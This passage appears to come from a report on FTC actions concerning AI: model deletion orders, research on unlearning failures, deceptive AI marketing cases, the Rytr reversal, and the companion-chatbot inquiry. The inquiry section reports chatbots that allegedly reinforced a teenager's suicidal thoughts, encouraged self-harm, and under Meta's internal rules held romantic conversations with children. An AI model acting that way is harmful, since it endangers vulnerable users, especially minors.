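In the Rite Aid case, the FTC's main concern was how the pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had failed to test the technology's accuracy, enforce image quality standards and train employees properly, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for five years. It also had to delete the images and the models derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the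 same. It had 60 days to identify and instruct those who had received images, the HIPAA Journal reported. A vendor that ignored the instruction would not necessarily have violated anything.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

A model in training starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program shows it a small batch of examples, measures its error and changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. In simplified form:

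new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the batch

The gradient determines which way each weight moves and by how much. It depends on both the batch and the current weights, so one photo used early in training slightly alters every later step. By the end, the photo's influence is spread across the whole model and mixed with that of millions of others. Engineers can delete the photo from the training set, but they cannot find its contribution in the weights and subtract it.

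A company in this position has three options. It can delete the model and do without it. It can train a new model on lawful data, which removes the unlawful data's influence completely but costs roughly as much as the first training run. Or it can try machine unlearning, altering the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the unlawful data.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille et al., 2023) classifies the technical methods partly by how someone could verify them. Structural methods organize training so that removal is possible by design. Empirical methods aim for approximate removal, and someone may then have to measure how well it worked. The paper also classifies methods by when a developer has to apply them, which matters in an FTC case because by the time an investigator arrives, it is too late to change how the company trained its model.

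One structural method is to divide the data into 20 parts, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. If one person asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that saw that person's data, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But the FTC's cases usually concern many people. If 100 people's records are spread at random across the 20 parts, each part has a 99.4 percent chance of holding at least one of them, so the company will almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. The method works much better if the company kept each source of data separate from the start, as a cautious company might do with legally doubtful data.

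Differential privacy limits, during training, how much any one person's data can affect the model. It offers a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as more data has to be removed, and the model usually loses some accuracy.

Most unlearning methods for large language models are approximate. Typically, they train the finished model further to suppress the unwanted material while trying to preserve its other abilities. The material may seem forgotten but remain in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested "unlearned" models after compressing them by rounding their weights, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost before compression, and 83 percent after compression to four bits per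 weight. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

Keeping data out of training appears to be more reliable than making a model unlearn it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of several language models. The filtered models were far more resistant to later attempts to teach them the material than models treated after training. The study concerned dangerous knowledge, not personal data, and its models were small by frontier standards. But it suggests that an order to retrain a model without certain data would achieve more than an order to make the model unlearn it.

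*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists disgorgement and unlearning among the field's unsolved problems. The FTC would therefore take a risk if it accepted unlearning in place of deletion. It would need staff who could design a test that the company had not prepared for, and who knew that a model that passes one test can fail after a routine change such as compression.

### What would happen with a frontier model

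Everalbum's models had one purpose, and users' photos were a large part of their training data. A frontier model has many uses, and the improperly used data could be a much smaller share. Suppose a developer spent $500 million training a chatbot on 20 trillion words, and the FTC found that two billion of them, or 0.01 percent, came from private messages the developer had promised not to use. Under the Everalbum definition, the developer would have to delete the whole model.

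If every word had contributed equally, the messages would account for $50,000 of the training cost. A penalty should exceed the gain, because some violators are never caught. But even if the FTC caught only one violator in ten and multiplied the penalty by ten to compensate, it would come to $500,000, a thousandth of what the developer would lose. The equal-share assumption is crude, because private conversations may be scarce and unusually valuable for training a chatbot. But each word in the messages would have to be about a hundred times as valuable as the average word for them to account for even 1 percent of the model's cost.

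Yet the alternatives are weak. If the FTC gives up on deletion, a developer that violates Section 5 for the first time may keep its model and pay nothing. The threat of deletion could still help in negotiations, but only if the developer believes the commissioners might carry it out. A popular model may have millions of users who did nothing wrong, and many businesses may depend on it.

A compromise would be to let the developer keep the model for a limited time while training a replacement without the messages. Frontier developers replace their models often, so this would be much cheaper than immediate deletion, but it would also deter less. The old model could also influence its replacement, because developers often train new models partly on text generated by older ones.

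The same problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may never have been trained directly on the private messages, so a lawyer could dispute whether the developer had made it "using" them, as the Everalbum wording requires. Cambridge Analytica's order, which covered anything that "originated" even partly from the data, seems to reach further. On a strict reading, it might cover every later model in the same family, and the FTC would need the developer's training records to determine which models belong to that family.

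Deletion may also come too late if the developer has published the model's weights, because people around the world can download and copy them. An FTC order binds only the company and those who act with it and know of the order, so it does not cover most people who downloaded the model earlier. The developer could take down its own copy and tell known recipients to do the same, as Rite Aid had to. Beyond that, deletion would mostly stop the developer from profiting, the remedy's original purpose, and would do little for the people whose messages were in the data.

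Verifying deletion would be difficult even if the developer had never released the weights. A large training run leaves many saved intermediate versions, backups and copies for different products. An FTC technologist could ask for a list of every stored version and compare the files' digital fingerprints with those of the models in use. This might catch a careless company, but it could not prove that no hidden copy existed. If the developer chose unlearning instead, the proper comparison would be with a model trained identically but without the messages. Nobody would have built that model, because unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of doing so.

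In practice, the FTC would depend heavily on the developer's sworn statement. The statement has some value because executives fear perjury charges and employees can report a lie, but it is much weaker evidence than the agency's own verification would be.

### The legal arguments

Former commissioner Rebecca Slaughter defended the remedy in a 2021 law journal article. She wrote that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it" (quoted in Mintz, 2024). She argued that the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" authorizes the remedy. Without it, a company could collect data illegally, train a model quickly and then delete data it no longer needed.

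Tiffany Li argued in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that a right to have one's data deleted does not remove the data's lasting imprint on a model, which she called an "algorithmic shadow". But she worried that forced destruction could hurt small startups more than large companies. The terms that Amazon and Ring obtained from the FTC give some support to this concern.

The main objection is proportionality. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the usual form of the order ignores how much the illicit data contributed to the model, or whether it contributed at all. He would keep the remedy but have courts and agencies apply the traditional principles of equity, the body of law that governs injunctions. They would consider how culpable the company was, how the hardship on each side compares and whether a narrower order would be enough. In an early version of the argument,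 *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), he gave the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI as a case in which deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law.

These principles would probably have allowed the Everalbum order, since the company had misled its users and the models depended on their photos. The same principles would make it hard to justify destroying the chatbot in the example above, unless the developer had broken its promise deliberately or the model was leaking the messages to other users.

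In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, is concerned that the remedy has expanded well beyond unlawfully collected data, and that other enforcers and private litigants have begun to invoke it. Deleting a model clearly makes sense when the company did something wrong in building it. When the harm comes from how people use the model, as it mostly did at Rite Aid, better testing or limits on use may solve the problem at less cost. A store could also delete one inaccurate system and buy another just as bad. Deletion alone would not have dealt with that risk at Rite Aid, but the order's five-year ban did.

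It is also uncertain whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested the case. None of the seven orders settles this, because six of the companies agreed to their terms and Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case. The FTC would have a fairly strong position if it used its own administrative process, because the Supreme Court held in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946) that courts should not interfere with the agency's choice of remedy unless it has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practices. Destroying a model built on unlawfully obtained data seems to pass that test easily.

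The outcome is harder to predict in a lawsuit under Section 13(b), where *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* limits the agency to injunctions. A developer could argue that destroying a valuable asset punishes past conduct. The FTC could answer that using the model is a continuing wrong, which an injunction is meant to stop. The FTC has the better argument when the model still exploits people's data, but its argument is less convincing when the data made no detectable difference to the model. The developer would then have good reason to litigate, since the legal fees would be tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model.

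### Since January 2025

The FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to delete a trained model since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The commissioners may have turned against the remedy, or it may only be that no suitable case has reached a settlement. Three of the remedy's most prominent supporters, Chopra, Slaughter and former chair Lina Khan, have left the agency, and the current leadership is wary of burdening AI developers.

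The commission issued the Cambridge Analytica order under Joseph Simons, a Republican chairman appointed by Trump. It also approved the proposed Everalbum settlement 5–0 during his tenure, according to the FTC, so the remedy did not begin as a partisan project. Ferguson objected to the Rytr order because he said the agency was penalizing a developer for what its customers might do. That objection would not apply to a developer that had itself taken the data unlawfully.

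In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed how model deletion had become a candidate remedy for many kinds of AI harm. The older orders remain in force. Everalbum's lasts until at least May 2041, so if Paravision were found to have kept one of the forbidden models, the FTC could seek civil penalties without having to win a new argument about the remedy.

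## Operation AI Comply and the cases over false AI claims, from 2024

Besides its deletion orders over how companies had built their models, the FTC has brought cases over what companies promised their AI products could do. On September 25, 2024, it announced five of these cases together as Operation AI Comply. Chair Lina Khan said the cases made clear that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

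The main facts, mostly from the FTC's announcement, are these:

| Company | What it sold | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer", by subscription | It never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 and a warning to people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 |
| Rytr | A writing assistant with an option for reviews and testimonials | It gave subscribers the means to write fake reviews | A ban on selling review-writing services, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 |
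| Ascend Ecom | Online stores supposedly run with "cutting edge" AI | Its promises of five-figure monthly incomes cost customers at least $25 million | A ban on marketing business opportunities; assets handed over for refunds |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000 | It had no evidence that clients could make $10,000 a month | A ban on marketing business opportunities; assets handed over for refunds |
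| FBA Machine | Online stores with "AI-powered" pricing tools | Its income guarantees cost customers more than $15.9 million | A court halted the business and appointed a receiver while the case continued |

The bans on Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders came in mid-2025, according to an update to Werner (2024), *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*.

### Fraud that mentions AI

The three online-store cases would have looked much the same without any AI. Ascend charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open a store on a site such as Amazon or Walmart, and required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock. Whether the software used machine learning hardly matters to proving fraud, because an investigator has to compare the promised income with what customers earned, which takes bank records and witnesses.

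FTC staff themselves described the three as "oldies but not-so-goodies", a phrase that the law firm Reed Smith repeated in *Rewriting Rytr*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) grouped DoNotPay with them as a routine deception case and treated only Rytr as new. The old-fashioned frauds also involved most of the money. The FTC alleged losses of about $41 million in the Ascend and FBA Machine cases, more than 200 times what DoNotPay paid. The number of "AI cases" the FTC has brought is therefore a poor measure of its ability to examine AI.

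Some later cases are similar. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational software that it said could replace human sales and service staff. Much of the complaint was about earnings claims and refund guarantees, and the agency said some customers had lost as much as $250,000. Cleo AI, a cash advance app, uses an AI classifier to decide how much to lend. But Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* explains that the FTC's deception charge was that Cleo misled customers about the size and timing of their advances. Investigators could check that without examining the classifier.

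The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned how well its product worked. The company told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an e-mail address. Testing a chatbot's legal work would be a sizable project, because lawyers would have to write the questions and grade the answers. The FTC did not have to run such a test, because its allegation that DoNotPay had never run one was enough for the charge.

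### Substantiation

The FTC could proceed this way because of its substantiation rule, which requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. The FTC set out the rule in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. How much evidence a seller needs depends on the kind of claim and product, what happens if the claim is false, how much testing would cost, and what experts in the field consider adequate. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a laboratory test, the seller must have at least that level of proof.

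Suppose a company advertises in January that its phone app is 95 percent accurate at telling whether a wild mushroom is poisonous, but it has not tested the app. In June it tries the app on 1,000 customers' photos, and the app gets 960 right. The claim may have been true all along, but the company still violated the rule from January to June because it had no evidence for the claim.

Now suppose the company had tested the app the previous December on 1,000 photos, 100 of which showed poisonous mushrooms. The app passed 40 of those as safe and rejected 10 edible ones, so it was right on 950 photos, or 95 percent. The company's 95 percent figure would be correct and backed by evidence, but the FTC could reasonably argue that it misled people, because the app missed 40 percent of the poisonous mushrooms, the mistake that can kill a customer. The FTC would also expect better evidence from this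 company than from one whose app names garden flowers.

Requiring sellers to substantiate their claims puts most of the technical work on them. The FTC can win without knowing how well a product performs if the seller has no test results, or has results only for some other use. This greatly helps an agency with few technologists, but it helps much less when the seller has many tests of its own, because FTC staff must then find the flaws in them.

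### Workado: a number from a student thesis

In the three cases that depended most on measurement, the figures that contradicted the companies' claims came from outside the FTC. The Workado case is the easiest to follow because the FTC traced the number to its source.

Workado ran a website that highlighted sentences likely written by an AI model. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. From September 2023, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleged that students in Norway, not Workado, had made the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. It also alleged that the students had trained the model only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

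The students also published their test results. The model scored 98.3 percent on academic text, and Workado used that figure to sell the detector to marketers. The students' best result on non-academic text, a mix of human and AI writing, was 74.5 percent. The model correctly classified only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

These last two numbers measure different things. If both came from one test with 1,000 texts of each kind, the model caught 532 of the AI texts. To reach 74.5 percent overall, or 1,490 right answers out of 2,000, it must also have cleared 958 of the 1,000 human texts. Accuracy then depends heavily on what people submit:

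accuracy = share of AI texts × 53.2% + share of human texts × 95.8%

This gives about 57 percent for a marketing firm where AI writes 90 percent of the drafts, and about 92 percent for a magazine where AI writes 10 percent of the submissions. Workado's claim was unsupported for both customers, but the product was far worse for the marketing firm.

The FTC blurred this distinction in its April 2025 press release announcing the case, which gave 53 percent as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", although by the complaint's own definition that rate was at most 74.5 percent. The release also credited "independent testing", but the students, though independent of Workado, were testing their own model. Neither slip weakened the case, since all of these figures are far below 98.3 percent, but a company that contested its case would have put more emphasis on them.

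Nothing in the complaint suggests that FTC staff ran the detector themselves. They could have done so fairly cheaply, because the model was free to download, and a test on real marketing copy would have been closer to customers' use than the students' data. But the substantiation rule made such a test unnecessary.

The FTC made the order final in August 2025, under Ferguson, and required no payment from Workado. For 20 years, the company may not make claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and it must post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). CyberScoop took this to mean that Workado must keep retesting and updating its software as new models appear. In practice, Workado does have to retest if it keeps advertising a number, since a test against GPT-4 shows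 little about how the detector performs on later models. But the order doesn't require the company to improve its detector.

### Evolv: knives, laptops and an edited report

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. More than 800 schools had them by November 2024, when the FTC announced a settlement with Evolv. The company had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, and would cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

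Setting such a scanner to a higher sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a school's Evolv scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means half of everyone walking through, a school of 1,000 students would have needed staff to check about 500 of them every morning, although Evolv had promised that schools would need fewer staff.

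This evidence came from a school that had bought the product. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the only publicly known formal test of the scanners, at an Ohio stadium in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report with fairly good results. A 52-page version, released by mistake, showed that the scanners had caught only 58 percent of knives, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

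Evolv had advertised the center as "fully independent". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove unfavorable findings from the report. This may be the more useful part of the case for future AI enforcement, because developers often cite outside evaluations, and investigators can check who designed a test and edited the results even if they can't repeat the test.

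Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The settlement left the scanners on the market. But the FTC had alleged that they failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, so its complaint seems to have been about more than marketing language.

The FTC got no money from Evolv, but it got some schools the right to cancel multi-year contracts. The commissioners disagreed about whether the law allowed the cancellations. The agency had sued under Section 13(b), which allows only injunctions, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought that letting customers out of their contracts was rescission, a remedy that requires a different kind of case. Ferguson answered that rescission also returns what the customer has already paid, whereas this order only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments. He conceded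 that the order was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. If courts accept his view, the FTC can hurt a subscription business financially after a first violation, which could matter for AI companies that sell long contracts.

### IntelliVision: a result on a public website

IntelliVision sold face recognition software, which its parent company put into home security systems. IntelliVision claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, had been trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled with a photo.

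The contrary evidence came from NIST's face recognition tests, which Everalbum had also entered. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC pointed out that NIST's public results showed error rates that varied with sex and region of birth. In December 2023, IntelliVision was not in the top 100 by false non-match rate, which measures how often a system fails to recognize the same person in two pictures. On the claim about training data, the FTC alleged that the company had used about 100,000 people's faces and generated variants to get a larger number. That information presumably came from IntelliVision's own records, since NIST tests finished algorithms rather than training data.

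NIST was a nearly ideal source of evidence for the FTC. It had designed the test before there was a dispute and had no stake in the outcome, and the company had volunteered to take part. Few AI products have a public test of this quality, so the case does not show that the FTC could have made the same charge about other products, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The word "bias" caused more difficulty because a system can treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose a face-recognition lock wrongly rejects one in 100 men and three in 100 women. The maker could equalize these rates by loosening the matching standard for women, but the lock would then admit more female strangers. Ferguson supported the settlement but wrote separately that he did not read it as defining an unbiased system as one with equal error rates. The FTC could leave the definition open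 because IntelliVision had no adequate tests to support its claim, but the agency would have to choose a definition if a company had a serious fairness study.

IntelliVision also paid nothing. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over a browser tool that it said could use AI to make any website meet the standard guidelines for accessibility to disabled people. The FTC alleged that the tool did not do this, and that accessiBe had presented reviews by people connected with the company as independent. The claim about accessibility is easier to test than most claims about AI because the guidelines are published criteria, and an investigator can check a web page against many of them directly.

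### The case against Rytr

The Rytr case was about whether a company that had not lied about its own software could still break the law by selling a tool that helps other people lie.

Rytr offered "Testimonial & Review" as one use of its writing assistant. A subscriber typed a few words, and the software returned a detailed review. The FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the subscriber had never supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. Some subscribers generated hundreds of reviews, and a few generated tens of thousands.

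The agency had two theories. The first was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which is an old doctrine. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear with misleading wool labels to shopkeepers who knew what the labels meant. The Supreme Court still held the manufacturer responsible because it had given the shopkeepers the means to mislead their customers. The second theory was unfairness, on the grounds that large numbers of fake reviews would hurt shoppers and honest competitors, who could not easily avoid the harm.

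Khan and the two other Democrats voted for the settlement. Ferguson and Holyoak, the two Republicans, voted against it, objecting that the FTC was treating the possibility of misuse as a violation. Ferguson did not object to the sweep's other four AI cases, which the commission had approved 5–0.

The strongest defense of the Rytr order is based on what the product did. An honest review reports the writer's own experience, and software that invents that experience has few honest uses. Nobody has tried tens of thousands of products, so the users who generated the most reviews were very probably faking them, and Rytr could see how many they generated. The FTC cannot easily find thousands of anonymous reviewers, while Rytr could solve much of the problem by removing one option. The settlement did not affect the rest of the writing assistant.

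The underwear labels in *Winsted Hosiery*, however, were misleading when they left the factory, while a draft from Rytr's software became deceptive only if someone posted it without correcting it. A person who dislikes writing might reasonably ask for a draft and change the details. The FTC counted the reviews that subscribers had generated, but in its announcement it did not identify any that had misled a shopper. If possible misuse were enough, the same reasoning could apply to any chatbot that will write a review or a phishing e-mail on request. The FTC had also just adopted a more direct way to deal with the wrongdoers, a rule that let it seek civil penalties from people who write, buy or sell fake reviews.

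The critics were right that the evidence of injury was thin, but the FTC might have been able to strengthen it. A technologist could have taken a sample of reviews from Rytr's logs and searched for the same sentences on shopping sites. A few hundred matches would have been evidence of actual harm rather than probable harm, and the reviewers' accounts might have shown whether they had bought the products. The FTC reported no search of this kind.

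### The AI Action Plan and the reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed a review of "all FTC final orders, consent decrees, and injunctions" and told the agency to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC first acted on that instruction on December 22, 2025, when it set aside the Rytr order, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Meador made the decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Rytr agreed to the change.

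The commissioners vacated the order because they concluded that the facts in the 2024 complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. The FTC said it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

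The first reason matters more for other companies because a finding about Section 5 is a statement of what the law requires, while the next administration could reverse, on policy grounds, a finding that an order burdens innovation. The law firm Parker Poe reads the Section 5 finding as ruling out cases that depend mainly on speculative misuse by customers (*FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, 2025). Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

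Still, no court ruled on the theory. Rytr settled in 2024 and consented again in 2025, so a later commission could bring a similar case and argue that its predecessors had misread the statute. The reversal also didn't weaken the FTC's position on false claims. In its December 2025 press release, quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the agency promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". It had finalized the Workado order a month after the AI Action Plan came out.

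The developer of a general-purpose model always had a stronger defense than Rytr, because its product has many lawful uses and it would be unlikely to advertise a feature for writing fake reviews. Since the reversal, it also has a good defense against a complaint that someone might misuse the model. That defense is much weaker if the developer knows that particular customers are committing fraud and keeps serving them, because the harm is then no longer hypothetical. To bring that case, the FTC would have to connect outputs to victims and show what the developer knew, so technical evidence is more important after the reversal than it was under Khan.

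### The policy statement on state AI laws

The White House also asked the FTC to use its deception power against state regulation. A December 2025 executive order required the agency to explain within 90 days when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The theory was that a developer would be deceiving its users if a state forced it to make its model less truthful.

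The 90 days ran out in March 2026. The FTC responded on July 1 with its proposed AI statement and took comments until the end of the month, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC wrote that a company that distorts its system's outputs may be deceiving users, even if it does so to comply with state law. It gave Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

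Colorado was an awkward example because the legislature had already repealed the disputed provision, as Stateline reported. That provision was against discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and health care. The revised law focuses on technology used for "consequential decisions" about consumers.

The legal argument has a larger problem. Federal law can override a state law without saying so if a company cannot obey both, but the FTC conceded in its proposal that a company may avoid deception by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. A developer could therefore follow Colorado's law, disclose that it had done so and satisfy the FTC as well. The International Center for Law & Economics found the discussion of preemption so brief that it might mislead companies and courts, and argued that the established kinds of implied preemption fit the FTC Act poorly. Andy Jung of TechFreedom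 had warned months earlier, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026), that the agency had little power to do what the order called for.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the whole proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This objection is strongest where accuracy is itself in dispute. Workado's detector could be judged right or wrong about a text, but political questions often have no agreed right answer, and the FTC would have to choose one before it could accuse a developer of suppressing it.

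A policy statement does not repeal state laws or bind courts, so Colorado's law stands unless a judge or Congress overrides it. The proposal puts more pressure on developers, who could face a federal investigation for quietly complying with a state requirement. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, about nine months after the executive order's deadline.

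## The inquiry into companion chatbots, from September 2025

Most of the companies that the FTC accused of making false claims about AI were small. In September 2025, it began a study of companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to much as they would to a friend. It ordered seven companies, including some of the largest in AI, to explain what they do to protect children, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

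On Character.AI, users talk to "characters" that may be cartoon figures, celebrities or self-described psychologists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A character is mostly a set of written instructions about how to behave. The company's software sends these instructions and the recent conversation to a language model, which writes a reply that fits both. A user who keeps returning to a dark subject therefore adds more text on that subject for the reply to fit. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

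The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines companions broadly, as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. This includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells mainly as a general assistant. The broad definition makes sense because a teenager can confide in a homework tool, but it also means that the study covers products with little in common.

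### What prompted the inquiry

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that the company's chatbots had fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had told him that he didn't "owe anyone" his survival. Commissioner Mark Meador cited the case when the FTC opened its study, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

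*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion chatbot companies had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. A settlement does not determine whether a chatbot's words caused a death. Saved conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, but causation is much harder to establish.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's written internal rules had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. For a regulator, such a document is in some ways better evidence than a disturbing chatbot conversation, because the company cannot explain it as a rare malfunction.

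The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* names no company. It cites media reports suggesting that some companies had released companions without adequately evaluating the risks to children. The commissioners were also concerned that children would share private information with a program that talks like a trusted friend. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). Her own statement mentions reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

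### The questions

The three commissioners voted unanimously to send 6(b) orders, which compel companies to answer questions for a study, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic did not receive one. Each company had 45 days to respond, and a company official had to swear to the answers. Most of the questions covered the period since January 2022.

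The FTC asked each company which harms it had tested for before releasing each version of its chatbot, how it had measured them, what result it considered acceptable and who had approved the release. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered or tested but not adopted, and why. The answers about rejected safeguards could be the most useful in a later case. A company that knew of a cheap and effective safeguard but rejected it to keep users chatting would have trouble showing that the benefits of its decision outweighed the harm, as the unfairness test requires.

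The order requires the company to explain how it finds harmful replies after release, whether through software, human reviewers or complaints. For each reply it has linked to a harm, the company must give the date, the user's age group and what it did in response. It must produce documents about concerns that employees raised, which addresses Holyoak's worry directly. It must also explain how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, including with minors, and report how common they are.

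The FTC asked each company about every method it had used or considered for checking or estimating age, and what happens when a user's messages suggest the user is a child. The answers could expose a company to civil penalties under COPPA, the children's privacy law, which applies if the company knows it is collecting data from a child under 13, even if its terms of service exclude children.

Companies must also report monthly revenue and profit for each product and break down the revenue by source and age group. They must say whether they have linked revenue to the time people spend chatting, and which features they expect to make conversations longer or more frequent.

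The order asks for usage figures at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles, because an average can hide heavy users. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If 90 of 100 teenagers used a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other ten for 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. The 95th percentile would be 100 minutes, and the FTC would learn far more from that figure about the teenagers most at risk.

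### What the answers can show

The orders should give the FTC a good picture of what each company knew, what it measured and what it chose not to do. Few outsiders have seen such records. But if a company tested its chatbot poorly, even a sworn account of the test is weak evidence about the chatbot.

The incident counts would be especially easy to misread. If a company's monitoring catches 20 percent of harmful replies and finds 200 in a million conversations, the true number is about 1,000. If a competitor's monitoring catches 90 percent and finds 500, also in a million conversations, the true number is about 556. The competitor's chatbot is safer, but a table of reported incidents would make it look more than twice as dangerous. To correct for this, someone has to read a random sample of conversations, including those the monitoring did not flag. The order asks how the monitoring works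 but does not tell companies to draw such a sample.

Figures on children have a similar weakness. A 12-year-old who claims to be 19 will probably be counted as a young adult unless the company has another way to estimate age. The companies with the weakest age checks could therefore report the fewest children.

FTC technologists could fill some of these gaps by opening test accounts, posing as teenagers and holding long conversations with the chatbots. They would have to test soon after a problem came to light, because companies keep changing their products. In October 2026 a court released an unredacted version of Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, which describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior, but the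 company had added safeguards by then.

The commissioners authorized staff to use any compulsory process in the inquiry, so staff could follow up by demanding logs or testimony. The FTC has not announced any such follow-up or any testing of its own. It named two lead staff members, both in its Bureau of Consumer Protection, and did not mention its Office of Technology.

The study will also provide little information about older people, although the commissioners described the elderly as vulnerable in their resolution. The order lets companies put all users aged 25 or over into one group, so figures for older people will usually be combined with those for younger adults. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the leaders of the Senate's aging committee, wrote to Ferguson in February about the risks that chatbots pose to older adults and people with disabilities. In March 2026, members of the U.S. Senate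 asked the FTC to act against any deceptive selling of AI toys for young children, but none of the order's seven recipients is primarily a toy maker.

### The AI partnerships study

The FTC had already sent 6(b) orders to frontier developers in January 2024, when it asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the cloud companies' multibillion-dollar investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. FTC staff published their report a year later.

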